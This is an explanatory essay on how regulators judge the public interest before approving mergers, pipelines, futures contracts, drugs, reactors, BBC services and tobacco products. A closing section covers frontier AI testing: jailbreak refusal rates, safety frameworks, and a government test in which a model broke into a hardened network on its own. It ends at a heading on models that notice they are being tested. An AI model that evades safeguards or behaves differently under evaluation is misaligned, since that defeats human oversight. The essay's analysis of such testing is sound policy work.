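In July 2025 FERC conditionally approved Constellation Energy's $16.4 billion purchase of Calpine, a rival power producer. According to Utility Dive, Constellation agreed to sell four plants, with a combined capacity of 3,546 megawatts, in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. It also accepted limits until 2036 on its bids in PJM's capacity market, where generators are paid to be available.

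Public Citizen and two environmental groups had protested that the companies ignored the competition the public would lose and the risk that Constellation would withhold power, for instance by taking its nuclear plants out of the market and selling their output directly to data centres. FERC found no evidence that this would happen. PJM's independent market monitor had objected that the capacity market was already uncompetitive, and FERC answered that PJM had rules to control the problem.

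In December 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop the deal and filed a proposed settlement the same day. According to the Federal Register notice, it was concerned about competition in Texas and in part of the PJM region around southeastern Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Steptoe's *DOJ Challenges Constellation-Calpine Merger* reports that the settlement required the sale of one more PJM plant than FERC had. The two agencies examined the same merger within six months and disagreed about the remedy. They did agree on the four plants, and the radio commissioners usually agreed on much less. But the agencies apply different laws, so this isn't a clean test of whether the screen produces agreement.

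NextEra's proposed $67 billion merger with Dominion is harder to judge by the index, because market shares do not capture how a company behaves. Howland (2026), in *Sen. King urges FERC to reject $67B NextEra-Dominion merger*, reports that Senator Angus King of Maine cited NextEra's efforts to kill a transmission project in New England as a sign of how the merged company might stifle competition. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ closes NextEra-Dominion antitrust probe as state hearings continue*, reports that the Justice Department closed its investigation in November after the companies promised to let a market monitor examine proposed plant closures. At hearings in Virginia, executives faced questions about how to quantify the benefits to customers, the kind of estimate FERC had stopped requiring in 1996.

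### Gas pipelines and gas exports

A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline needs FERC to certify that the "public convenience and necessity" requires it. Congress had used the same phrase for railways in 1920. Under the test FERC set out in 1999, it first asked whether the company could pay for the project without subsidies from its existing customers, and then whether the company had tried to limit the harm to those customers, to competing pipelines and to landowners along the route. If some harm remained, FERC weighed it against the project's public benefits, and it turned to a full environmental review only if the benefits were greater.

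FERC relied heavily on contracts as evidence that a pipeline was needed. If a gas buyer had signed up for most of the capacity, someone presumably wanted the gas. This was easy to check, and FERC rarely refused a pipeline. But the buyer was sometimes a sister company of the builder, and the builder could profit from construction whether or not anyone needed more gas. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the approval of a pipeline near St. Louis because FERC had relied on a single contract of this kind.

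Climate change was harder to fit into the 1999 questions, which concerned customers, competitors and landowners, because the carbon dioxide from burning the gas affects everyone. In 2017 the same appeals court ruled that FERC had to estimate the emissions from the power plants a Florida pipeline would supply, or explain why it could not. The court also thought FERC could refuse a pipeline because it would do too much environmental harm.

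In February 2022 three of the five commissioners voted to revise the policy. FERC would weigh environmental harm together with a project's other effects. If a project's emissions reached 100,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly what 22,000 cars emit, FERC would presume they were significant and prepare a full environmental impact statement. FERC did not specify how many tons would outweigh a city's need for gas.

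The industry and senators from both parties attacked the changes. Five weeks after the vote, all five commissioners agreed to turn the new policies into drafts, and in January 2025 FERC closed the proceeding on emissions.

The burden of proof is reversed for gas exports. The Department of Energy must approve them unless it finds them inconsistent with the public interest, and Congress has declared that exports to most countries that have a free trade agreement with the United States meet the standard. In January 2024 the Biden administration paused new approvals of exports to other countries while the department updated its studies of prices and climate effects. A federal judge blocked the pause that July. The department published its new study in December and estimated that unlimited export growth would raise American wholesale gas prices in 2050 by about 30%. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm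 warned against continuing as before.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the department to resume approvals. That May, after taking comments on the same study, the department concluded that more exports were in the public interest. The evidence had hardly changed in five months, but the new officials gave more weight to jobs, trade and allies' energy supplies, and the law did not prevent this.

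### Is a futures contract useful?

A futures contract sets a price today for something that will be delivered later. A baker who needs wheat in March can use one to avoid the risk of a price rise, which is called hedging. Someone who has no use for wheat can use the same contract to bet on its price. When Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974, it required exchanges to show that a new contract would not be "contrary to the public interest".

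The committees that wrote the law explained that the public-interest standard included an "economic purpose" test. In 1975 the CFTC said that to meet this test, an exchange had to show that businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or setting prices on more than an occasional basis. An exchange could show this by interviewing bakers and grain dealers. The criterion was narrower than "the public interest", and applicants knew what evidence to collect. It still depended on a forecast, since nobody had yet traded the contract.

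In 2000 Congress repealed the requirement, partly because exchanges complained that approval was slow while less regulated competitors could act immediately. An exchange can now certify for itself that a contract follows the law and start trading it the next business day. A new contract therefore trades unless someone acts to stop it, whereas before 2000 it stayed off the market until it was approved.

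Congress partly reversed itself in 2010 for event contracts, which pay out if a specified event occurs, such as a hurricane or a candidate's election. The CFTC may block an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it also finds the contract contrary to the public interest. In 2012 it blocked contracts on American elections, partly because it reasoned that businesses would not use them to hedge. This reasoning revived the economic purpose test, which Congress had repealed twelve years earlier, as one argument among several.

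The CFTC tried again in 2023, when the exchange Kalshi listed contracts on which party would control Congress. The agency classed the contracts as gaming and as illegal under state laws against election betting. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that elections are not games and that the contracts did not involve illegal activity as federal law uses the term. The CFTC therefore had no authority to consider whether they served the public interest. It dropped its appeal in May 2025.

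Kalshi had argued in that case that "gaming" meant contracts on games, such as the Super Bowl. In January 2025 it began offering contracts on sport. The CFTC could have reviewed them under Kalshi's own definition, but the law did not require it to. State gambling regulators ordered Kalshi to stop. A federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi in April 2025, and one in Maryland sided with the state in August. In February 2026 the CFTC, under a new chairman, withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban contracts on both elections and sport.

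### Why the merger screen lasted

Precision does not explain it. A limit of 100,000 tons is as exact as an index of 1,800, and it lasted five weeks.

A better explanation is that most people involved agreed that competition belonged in the test, and organised groups on both sides found the screen useful. In the 2012 review, the utilities' trade association defended it because companies could use it to predict whether they would have trouble. Municipal utilities, large industrial customers and consumer advocates wanted to keep the strict thresholds. These groups buy power, employ experts and can recalculate an applicant's figures. The economic purpose test had no such defenders in 2000. Exchanges wanted it removed, and the people it protected from useless contracts were scattered and mostly unaware of it.

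FERC also kept the most divisive questions out of the merger test by leaving household service to the states and relying on companies' promises about rates. It could not set climate change aside as easily. Pipeline opponents had few other federal officials to raise the issue with, and the commissioners disagreed about whether the law they administered let them address it.

The screen's survival is weaker evidence that it protects customers. In the 2012 review, one commenter urged FERC to study completed mergers to find out whether the thresholds had worked before changing them. FERC kept the thresholds and declined to open a general inquiry into its methods.

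## Approval before release, 1962 to 2025: drugs, reactors, BBC services and tobacco products

FERC kept its merger screen without studying how past mergers had affected customers. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first produce evidence of its effects by giving it to patients and measuring what happens. Regulators of nuclear reactors, BBC services and tobacco products have also had to decide in advance whether something was good enough for the public. They have usually had less evidence, because nobody can run a trial of a reactor accident or of a television service that does not exist yet.

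### Drugs: Congress specifies the proof

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, thought the safety data were poor. To keep the drug from being approved by default, she had to keep finding reasons to tell Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but relatively few in the United States.

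That October, Congress reversed the default, so that a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Companies also had to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section now requires applicants to submit "full reports" of their investigations, so they may not submit only the favorable ones.

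People could still argue about what "adequate and well-controlled" meant, so in 1970 the FDA defined that too. A study needed a stated objective, a way of assigning patients to groups that limited bias, and a comparison, for example with a placebo or an existing drug. Upjohn, which sold a popular combination of antibiotics called Panalba, went to court to keep it on the market, but the judges held that commercial success was not substantial evidence. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could deny a hearing to any company that had no study meeting the definition.

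The FDA applied the rule to drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing these for decades.

For a long time the FDA usually required two successful trials, because a useless drug can succeed in one by chance. By the usual statistical standard, it has a 2.5% chance of looking better than a placebo in one trial. The chance in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Since 1 useless drug in 40 would pass a single trial, catching those drugs depends on how good the confirmatory evidence is.

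A company can also find out before a trial what the FDA will accept. Under a provision in the U.S. Code (2020), the two may agree in writing on the trial's design and size. Once testing begins, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents or a senior official identifies a substantial scientific issue that bears on safety or effectiveness.

### How much benefit is enough?

The drug law is much less exact about the threshold. Congress did not specify how much harm a given benefit can justify, and the answer varies by disease. Doctors accept the risk of dangerous infections from a cancer drug, but not from a headache pill. Since 2012 Congress has required the FDA to use a structured framework for this judgement. Reviewers fill in a table covering the disease, the existing treatments, the new drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each, they record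 the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions. This lets an outsider see why the reviewers decided as they did, but the framework has no weights or total score, so another team could fill in the same table and decide differently.

The FDA's staff disagreed in this way about Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials because an early analysis predicted failure. With more data, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none. The FDA's clinical reviewers favoured the drug and its statistical reviewer opposed it. Ten of the 11 outside advisers thought the better trial could not serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, and the other was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through a route that allows approval based on a sign "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, in this case the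 removal of a protein from the brain. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

The FDA sometimes approves harmful drugs and sometimes keeps useful ones off the market. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. On the second kind of mistake, Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though the decline had begun a little before the law. Sick people who never received a useful drug are much harder to count than people injured by a harmful one.

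Trials take years, but the FDA aims to review most new drugs within ten months and urgent ones within six, counted from when it accepts an application as complete. Companies have paid fees since 1992 in return for such targets. The AI Now Institute, a research group, cites a 2022 estimate that these fees pay for 65% of the agency's work, and warns that negotiating them every five years gives the industry leverage. The fees made reviews faster, but it is harder to establish whether they also made them more lenient, for the reasons Carpenter and Moss gave.

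### Reactors: from "adequate protection" to a number

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires regulators to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define those words. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in the 1970s. According to its history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed until 1975 for estimating the overall risk of an American power reactor. Officials therefore imagined severe accidents and required designs that could withstand them.

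Regulators began by judging applications one at a time, relying largely on staff judgement. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) notes that this approach was flexible and easy to start but unpredictable. In the 1970s, officials changed their requirements while reactors were under construction, and the Congressional Budget Office identified the resulting redesigns as a major source of delay.

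After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. Several groups proposed numerical limits on risk. An industry forum wanted to limit the risk of death for the most exposed neighbour to 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute would have tolerated 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of routine living, while asking designers to aim for 1 in 100 million. They knew much the same engineering, so they differed mostly over how much risk the public should have to accept.

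The NRC held two workshops, published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted its safety goals in August 1986. In words, the goals were that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. The commissioners then attached two numbers:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
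- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

White works through the calculation. The NRC put the risk of accidental death in the United States at 5 in 10,000 a year, about half of it from road accidents. The limit for a plant is a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million a year. If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, about five would die in ordinary accidents every year, and a plant that just met the goal would kill one every 200 years on average. For cancer, the NRC started from 2 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which gives a limit of 2 in a million.

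The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had wanted 1%, and no calculation could have shown which figure was right.

The background figures also change for reasons unrelated to reactors. Accidental deaths rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 people between 2016 and 2022, mainly because of drug overdoses. Applying the percentage literally would now allow reactors to be about a third more dangerous. Cancer deaths have fallen to about 1.4 per 1,000, so a limit of 2 in a million is now about 0.14% of the cancer risk. For Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, who have the lowest rate, it is about 0.22%.

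### From deaths to damaged cores

A regulator cannot observe a risk of 5 in 10 million, so an analyst has to calculate it by estimating how often the plant's equipment will fail, how much radioactive material will escape, which way the wind will blow and how quickly people will leave. NRC staff therefore wanted surrogates, quantities that stand in for the risk of death and are easier to estimate. The two main ones are the frequencies of severe damage to the reactor core and of a large release of radioactivity before neighbours can evacuate.

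The staff derived them from a study of one plant, Surry in Virginia. For early deaths, they used a release that would give a person nearby about a 3% chance of dying. If that release were the only danger, its frequency could reach 0.0000005 ÷ 0.03, or about 1.7 in 100,000 a year, before the plant exceeded the goal. They rounded this down to 1 in 100,000. For cancer, the worst release would give each person about a 0.4% chance of a fatal case, so the same calculation gives 0.000002 ÷ 0.004, or 5 in 10,000 a year. The staff assumed every damaged core would lead to such a release, rounded down again, and set the limit for core damage at 1 in 10,000 a year.

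These assumptions are cautious. The release used to derive the core-damage figure accounted for only 0.2% of Surry's estimated cancer risk. The derivation also makes the figure look more scientific than it was, since the NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980 a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a fuel melt, before anyone had done the Surry calculation.

Core damage is a reasonably valid surrogate for danger to the public at large water-cooled reactors, but perhaps a poor one at other reactors. White points out that a 5-megawatt microreactor holds a tiny fraction of the radioactive material in a plant like Surry, which produces more than 2,400 megawatts of heat. Damage to the microreactor's core might hurt nobody outside the fence.

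If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the roughly 94 reactors in the United States would have about one such accident a century. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe core damage, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 a year, a somewhat higher rate. Five events are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since a single tsunami caused three of them and Chernobyl had a design that no American regulator would have licensed. But it is hard to argue from this record that the calculated frequencies are all too pessimistic.

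### A goal that never became a rule

The NRC has never made its safety goals a licensing requirement. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for that. A plant that complies with the NRC's detailed engineering rules counts as adequately protecting the public, and staff use the goals to help judge whether those rules are strict enough.

The goals matter most when the NRC considers ordering improvements at an existing plant. Unless adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must show a "substantial increase" in safety that justifies the cost. Staff guidelines treat lowering the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year as clearly substantial. The commissioners had treated the goals as the point at which a reactor is safe enough to need no further regulation, but in 2007 the staff proposed making them the minimum that every new design must meet.

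In 1986 the commissioners suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and asked their staff to work out the details. After years of trying to define "large", the staff had concluded by 1993 that any definition would, at that frequency, be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. The commissioners let them end the work.

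The goals also leave out sabotage, because nobody knew how to estimate its probability. They leave out contaminated land as well. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, more than 150,000 people left their homes, but radiation killed few people, if any. A test that counts only radiation deaths would miss almost all of this harm. The NRC's advisory committee wanted to explore whether the rules should give more weight to such losses, but in 2013 the commissioners chose to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

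In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. Staff drafts would have made the health goals binding for the first time. All four commissioners voted against this, mostly because they thought it too inflexible, and in March 2024 they told the staff to require a "comprehensive" measure of risk instead. The final rule came in March 2026. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and do not have to keep showing that they meet them once the plant is running. Some fixed numbers remain, including a radiation dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the site boundary in the accidents a plant must be designed to handle, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

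For overall risk, though, officials have to decide whether the applicant's chosen measure provides "an appropriate level of safety", which is about as vague as "adequate protection". This standard may still be right for unfamiliar designs, but it moves the dispute about numbers back into individual applications.

Reviews have been slow. NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in 2020, and the certification took effect in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

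### The BBC's public value test

British households pay for the BBC through a television licence fee, so a new BBC service can take audiences from companies that depend on advertising or subscriptions. A new royal charter that took effect in 2007 created the BBC Trust to oversee the corporation. Before the BBC could make a significant change to its services, the Trust had to carry out a public value test, normally within six months.

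The test had two parts. The Trust's staff assessed public value, meaning how many people the service would reach, what it would do for them as citizens, how good it would be and whether it was worth the money. Ofcom, the communications regulator, assessed the effect on the market. The Trust could then approve the service only if its likely public value justified any likely harm to competitors.

Separating the two assessments kept BBC managers, who had every reason to play down the harm to competitors, from estimating that harm themselves. But the charter's framework included no method for weighing the benefit of informed citizens against newspapers' lost revenue. Some competitors also doubted that the Trust could judge the BBC's plans fairly, because it was part of the BBC.

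The first test covered the iPlayer, which would let people watch programmes over the internet for a week after broadcast. The Trust expected high public value, since viewers could catch up on programmes they had already paid for. Ofcom expected real harm to DVD sales and commercial download services, and was mostly concerned about particular features. The Trust approved the plan in April 2007 after cutting those features back. For example, managers had wanted to let viewers keep downloaded programmes for 13 weeks, but the Trust allowed 30 days. It also restricted which series people could collect in full, and kept classical music out of the free audio downloads.

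In 2008 the BBC proposed to spend £68 million on video news for about 60 local websites. Ofcom thought this could cut the revenue of commercial local news providers by up to 4% and discourage them from investing online. The BBC Trust found that people wanted better local news, but that this service would reach few of the people the BBC served badly, partly because they would have needed broadband. The Trust rejected the plan provisionally that November and finally in February 2009.

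Neither case required much weighing of public value against harm. Local video had modest public value and significant harm, so both assessments supported refusal. With the iPlayer, the Trust changed the service to reduce the harm. The use of such changes is probably the most useful lesson of the test, because officials who disagree about how much a benefit is worth may still agree on a condition that removes most of the harm. The case for refusing local video looks weaker in hindsight, since local newspapers kept closing without competition from it.

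The next charter abolished the Trust in 2017 and replaced the test with a "public interest test". The BBC's own board now applies it first, and must find that a material change serves the BBC's public purposes, that the BBC has taken reasonable steps to avoid unnecessary harm to competition, and that the public value justifies the remaining harm. Ofcom reviews the result and can block the change. In 2025 Ofcom applied a test with nearly the same wording as the board's and refused a spin-off of the music station Radio 2 that the board had wanted to launch.

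### Tobacco: what protects the public health?

When Congress put tobacco under the FDA in 2009, it could not require products to be "safe and effective", as it does for drugs, because no cigarette would qualify. Instead, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to consider the whole population, including whether the product makes current users more likely to quit and whether it makes non-users more likely to start.

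Suppose a mango-flavoured e-cigarette would lead 10,000 adult smokers to switch, gaining five years of life each, and 40,000 teenagers to take up vaping, losing one year each. The gain is 50,000 years and the loss is 40,000, so the FDA should approve it. But if a tenth of those teenagers later move on to cigarettes and lose another ten years each, the loss doubles to 80,000 and the FDA should refuse. Nobody knows that fraction until the product has been on sale for years. The burden of proof is on the maker, so the FDA will probably refuse whenever there is little evidence.

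The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 but let companies keep selling existing products while they prepared applications. By the final deadline in September 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. In the summer of 2021, its staff adopted a shortcut for flavoured products. They refused an application unless it included a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or other strong evidence showing that the flavour helped adult smokers switch or cut down more than a tobacco-flavoured product did. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), the FDA turned down more than a million applications that year.

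This was an excellent operational test because two reviewers can easily agree on whether a file contains a randomised trial. But applicants learned about it too late. Earlier FDA guidance had suggested that long-term studies might not be necessary, and many companies had relied on surveys and reviews of published research. The Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Decision* describes two makers of flavoured liquids that applied in 2020. About ten months later, the FDA refused their applications based on requirements it had just announced. The FDA had also said that plans for keeping products away from teenagers were critical, but it did not read these companies' plans, explaining that it had yet to see one that worked well enough.

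A federal appeals court in New Orleans sided with the companies in 2024, calling the FDA's conduct a "surprise switcheroo". Most other appeals courts had upheld nearly identical refusals, so judges disagreed about whether the FDA had changed its test.

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FDA on this point. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider whether people had seriously relied on the old one. Writing for the Court, Justice Samuel Alito found that the FDA had never promised in its guidance to accept weaker studies, so the refusals were consistent with it. He also held that a company's expectation of avoiding enforcement does not count as serious reliance, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*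 (2025).

The case went back to the appeals court, which had to decide whether reading the marketing plans could have made any difference, since the FDA had not read them. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the refusals, notes in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the FDA had refused other companies after reading very similar plans.

The Court addressed only whether the guidance was lawful. Cautious guidance that promises nothing is lawful, but it doesn't tell a company which study to pay for. The FDA could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing its shortcut a few years before the deadline, or by offering the kind of written agreement that drug companies can get. The counterargument is that the agency was still learning what the evidence looked like, and a promise made in 2019 might have forced it to approve products that attracted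 teenagers.

Delay did a different kind of harm with e-cigarettes than with drugs, because e-cigarettes were already on sale and sellers gained from every month without a decision. Juul applied in July 2020 and was refused in June 2022. It got the FDA to suspend and then withdraw the refusal, and won authorisation in July 2025, five years after applying under a law that allows 180 days. By then, most estimates put unauthorised products, many of them flavoured disposables from China, at more than half of American e-cigarette sales. The share of high-school students who vape fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024. But the pandemic, a higher legal age for buying tobacco and local bans on flavours came in the same years, so it is hard to know how much the premarket test contributed.

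### Products that change after approval

A developer can change an AI model's behaviour after release by training it further, editing its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools. Each of the four regimes has a rule for when a changed product needs a new review.

| Regime | Change that needs a new review | Who judges this first | How close to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Major changes to ingredients, manufacturing or label; minor ones go in an annual report | The company, under detailed FDA categories | Distant: the approved molecule stays the same |
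| Reactors | Anything that raises the risk or consequences of an accident more than minimally | The plant's owner | Partial: owners modify plants for decades |
| BBC services | A "material" change | The BBC, with Ofcom able to overrule it | Close: the iPlayer is software |
| Tobacco | Any change to the design, a part or an ingredient | The law itself leaves little to judge | Distant, and unworkable for weekly updates |

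The tobacco rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but an AI developer under it would need permission for every bug fix. The BBC's experience is more relevant because a series of changes that each looked modest turned the iPlayer from a catch-up service into something more like Netflix. Most programmes were at first available for seven days. The BBC extended this to 30 days in 2014, and then sought to keep programmes for a year. It thought some of the later changes were too small to need a test. Ofcom disagreed, and approved the longer window in 2019 after a full review.

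The regimes also depend on a clear moment of release. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's power comes from controlling entry to the market, since a company that cannot sell a drug without approval will run the trials the agency wants. AI has no comparable point of approval in most of the economy, and the institute points out that it would be hard to decide where to put one when many companies build systems only for their own use. Anyone proposing an "FDA for AI" would have to settle where approval applies before settling any questions about evidence.

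The worst reactor accidents, like the worst accidents with frontier models, are too rare and too terrible to learn about by trial. But reactor analysts can estimate the risk from long records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. Nobody has such records for AI models, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage their risks. It would be easy to set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but two competent analysts could easily produce estimates a thousandfold apart for the same model.

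The FDA has a closer precedent in its rules for medical devices, which include some AI software. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The manufacturer describes each change, how it will test the result and what score the updated version must reach, and can then release the update without a new application. This suits changes the manufacturer can describe beforehand, such as using images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays. A general-purpose model may gain abilities that its developer did not plan, so the developer would also have to commit to testing for those and to holding back any update that fails the tests.

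## Testing frontier models, 2019 to 2026: what the tests show and who runs them

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. AI researchers normally released their models so that others could check them and build on them, but OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations. The smallest version had about a twelfth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the largest.

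OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and let a few universities study the model. In one of these studies, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though spammers rarely disclose what software they use. Before the full release, two students had trained and published their own copy of the model.

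OpenAI had defended the delay as a benefit to the public, but it never said what credibility score, or how much misuse, would have made it withhold the full model. So nobody outside the company could have predicted its November decision from its February announcement.

In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. By then the company had a written policy for such decisions.

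### Safety frameworks and company duties

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which test results call for which precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies each promised to write one. Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it.

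OpenAI, for example, calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. Its 2025 framework still allowed the release of such a model if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, so the decision depended on the safeguards.

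In tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework set no acceptable failure rate, so the company's leaders had to judge whether Astra's 8.5% was low enough.

Some models are now tested before a company's own staff can use them. OpenAI blocked internal use of GPT-6 Astra until it had been through an alignment evaluation, a check for aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. This partly addresses the AI Now Institute's point that companies use powerful systems without releasing them.

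*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity, or said only that they "may consider" pausing. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

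These scores depend on the researchers' judgement and measure what companies wrote down, which may be less than what the companies do. But Stelling and colleagues also found the frameworks too vague to meet a fairly modest requirement, that an outsider be able to predict a company's decisions and tell whether it has kept its commitments.

Some developers also have a legal duty to consider the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

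The duty lets directors delay a profitable model without fearing that shareholders will sue them. It gives them little guidance on when to delay, because the law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors without a personal stake. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Members of the public therefore have fewer rights here than the television viewers of Jackson, Mississippi, gained in 1966.

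Delaware's attorney general got OpenAI to accept a stricter rule as a condition of not opposing its restructuring. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission and disregard shareholders' returns. But that mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is extremely broad.

### What the tests can measure

Present tests cover some parts of the public interest much better than others.

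| Criterion | How well tests measure it before release | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Fairly well for hacking, less well for biological weapons | How many people would try, and how often defenders would stop them |
| Loss of control | Partly | Whether the model behaves the same way outside a test |
| Reliability | Well on short questions | Long tasks in real workplaces |
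| Rights, such as privacy and equal treatment | Partly, but developers seldom report it | What happens when an employer or bank uses the model |
| Jobs | Hardly at all | Hiring and wages after employers adopt the model |
| Benefits | Hardly at all | Who gains, and compared with what |

Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to test because testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, spent five months building one called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Britain's national cybersecurity agency reviewed its design.

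*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing.

Twelve successes out of twelve give 95% confidence that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI tested only one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) cautions that the results do not reflect public use. Switching off the safeguards was the right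 way to measure what the model can do, but a regulator deciding on release would also need to know how often they fail.

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Irregular, another outside evaluator, had earlier reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the first model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of systems, but that its attacks failed against fully hardened targets. Both findings may be correct, since the evaluators used different targets. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" depends on the word "hardened", so two competent testers could disagree about whether a model meets it because each built a different network. A regulator could fix this by specifying the defences, much as the FDA in 1970 specified what counted as a "well-controlled" study.

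The risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon is harder to test because testers cannot safely let it try. They use substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed. On one such test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their expertise. This is strong evidence that the model has relevant knowledge, but a novice with the right answers may still fail in the laboratory.

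### Models that notice the test

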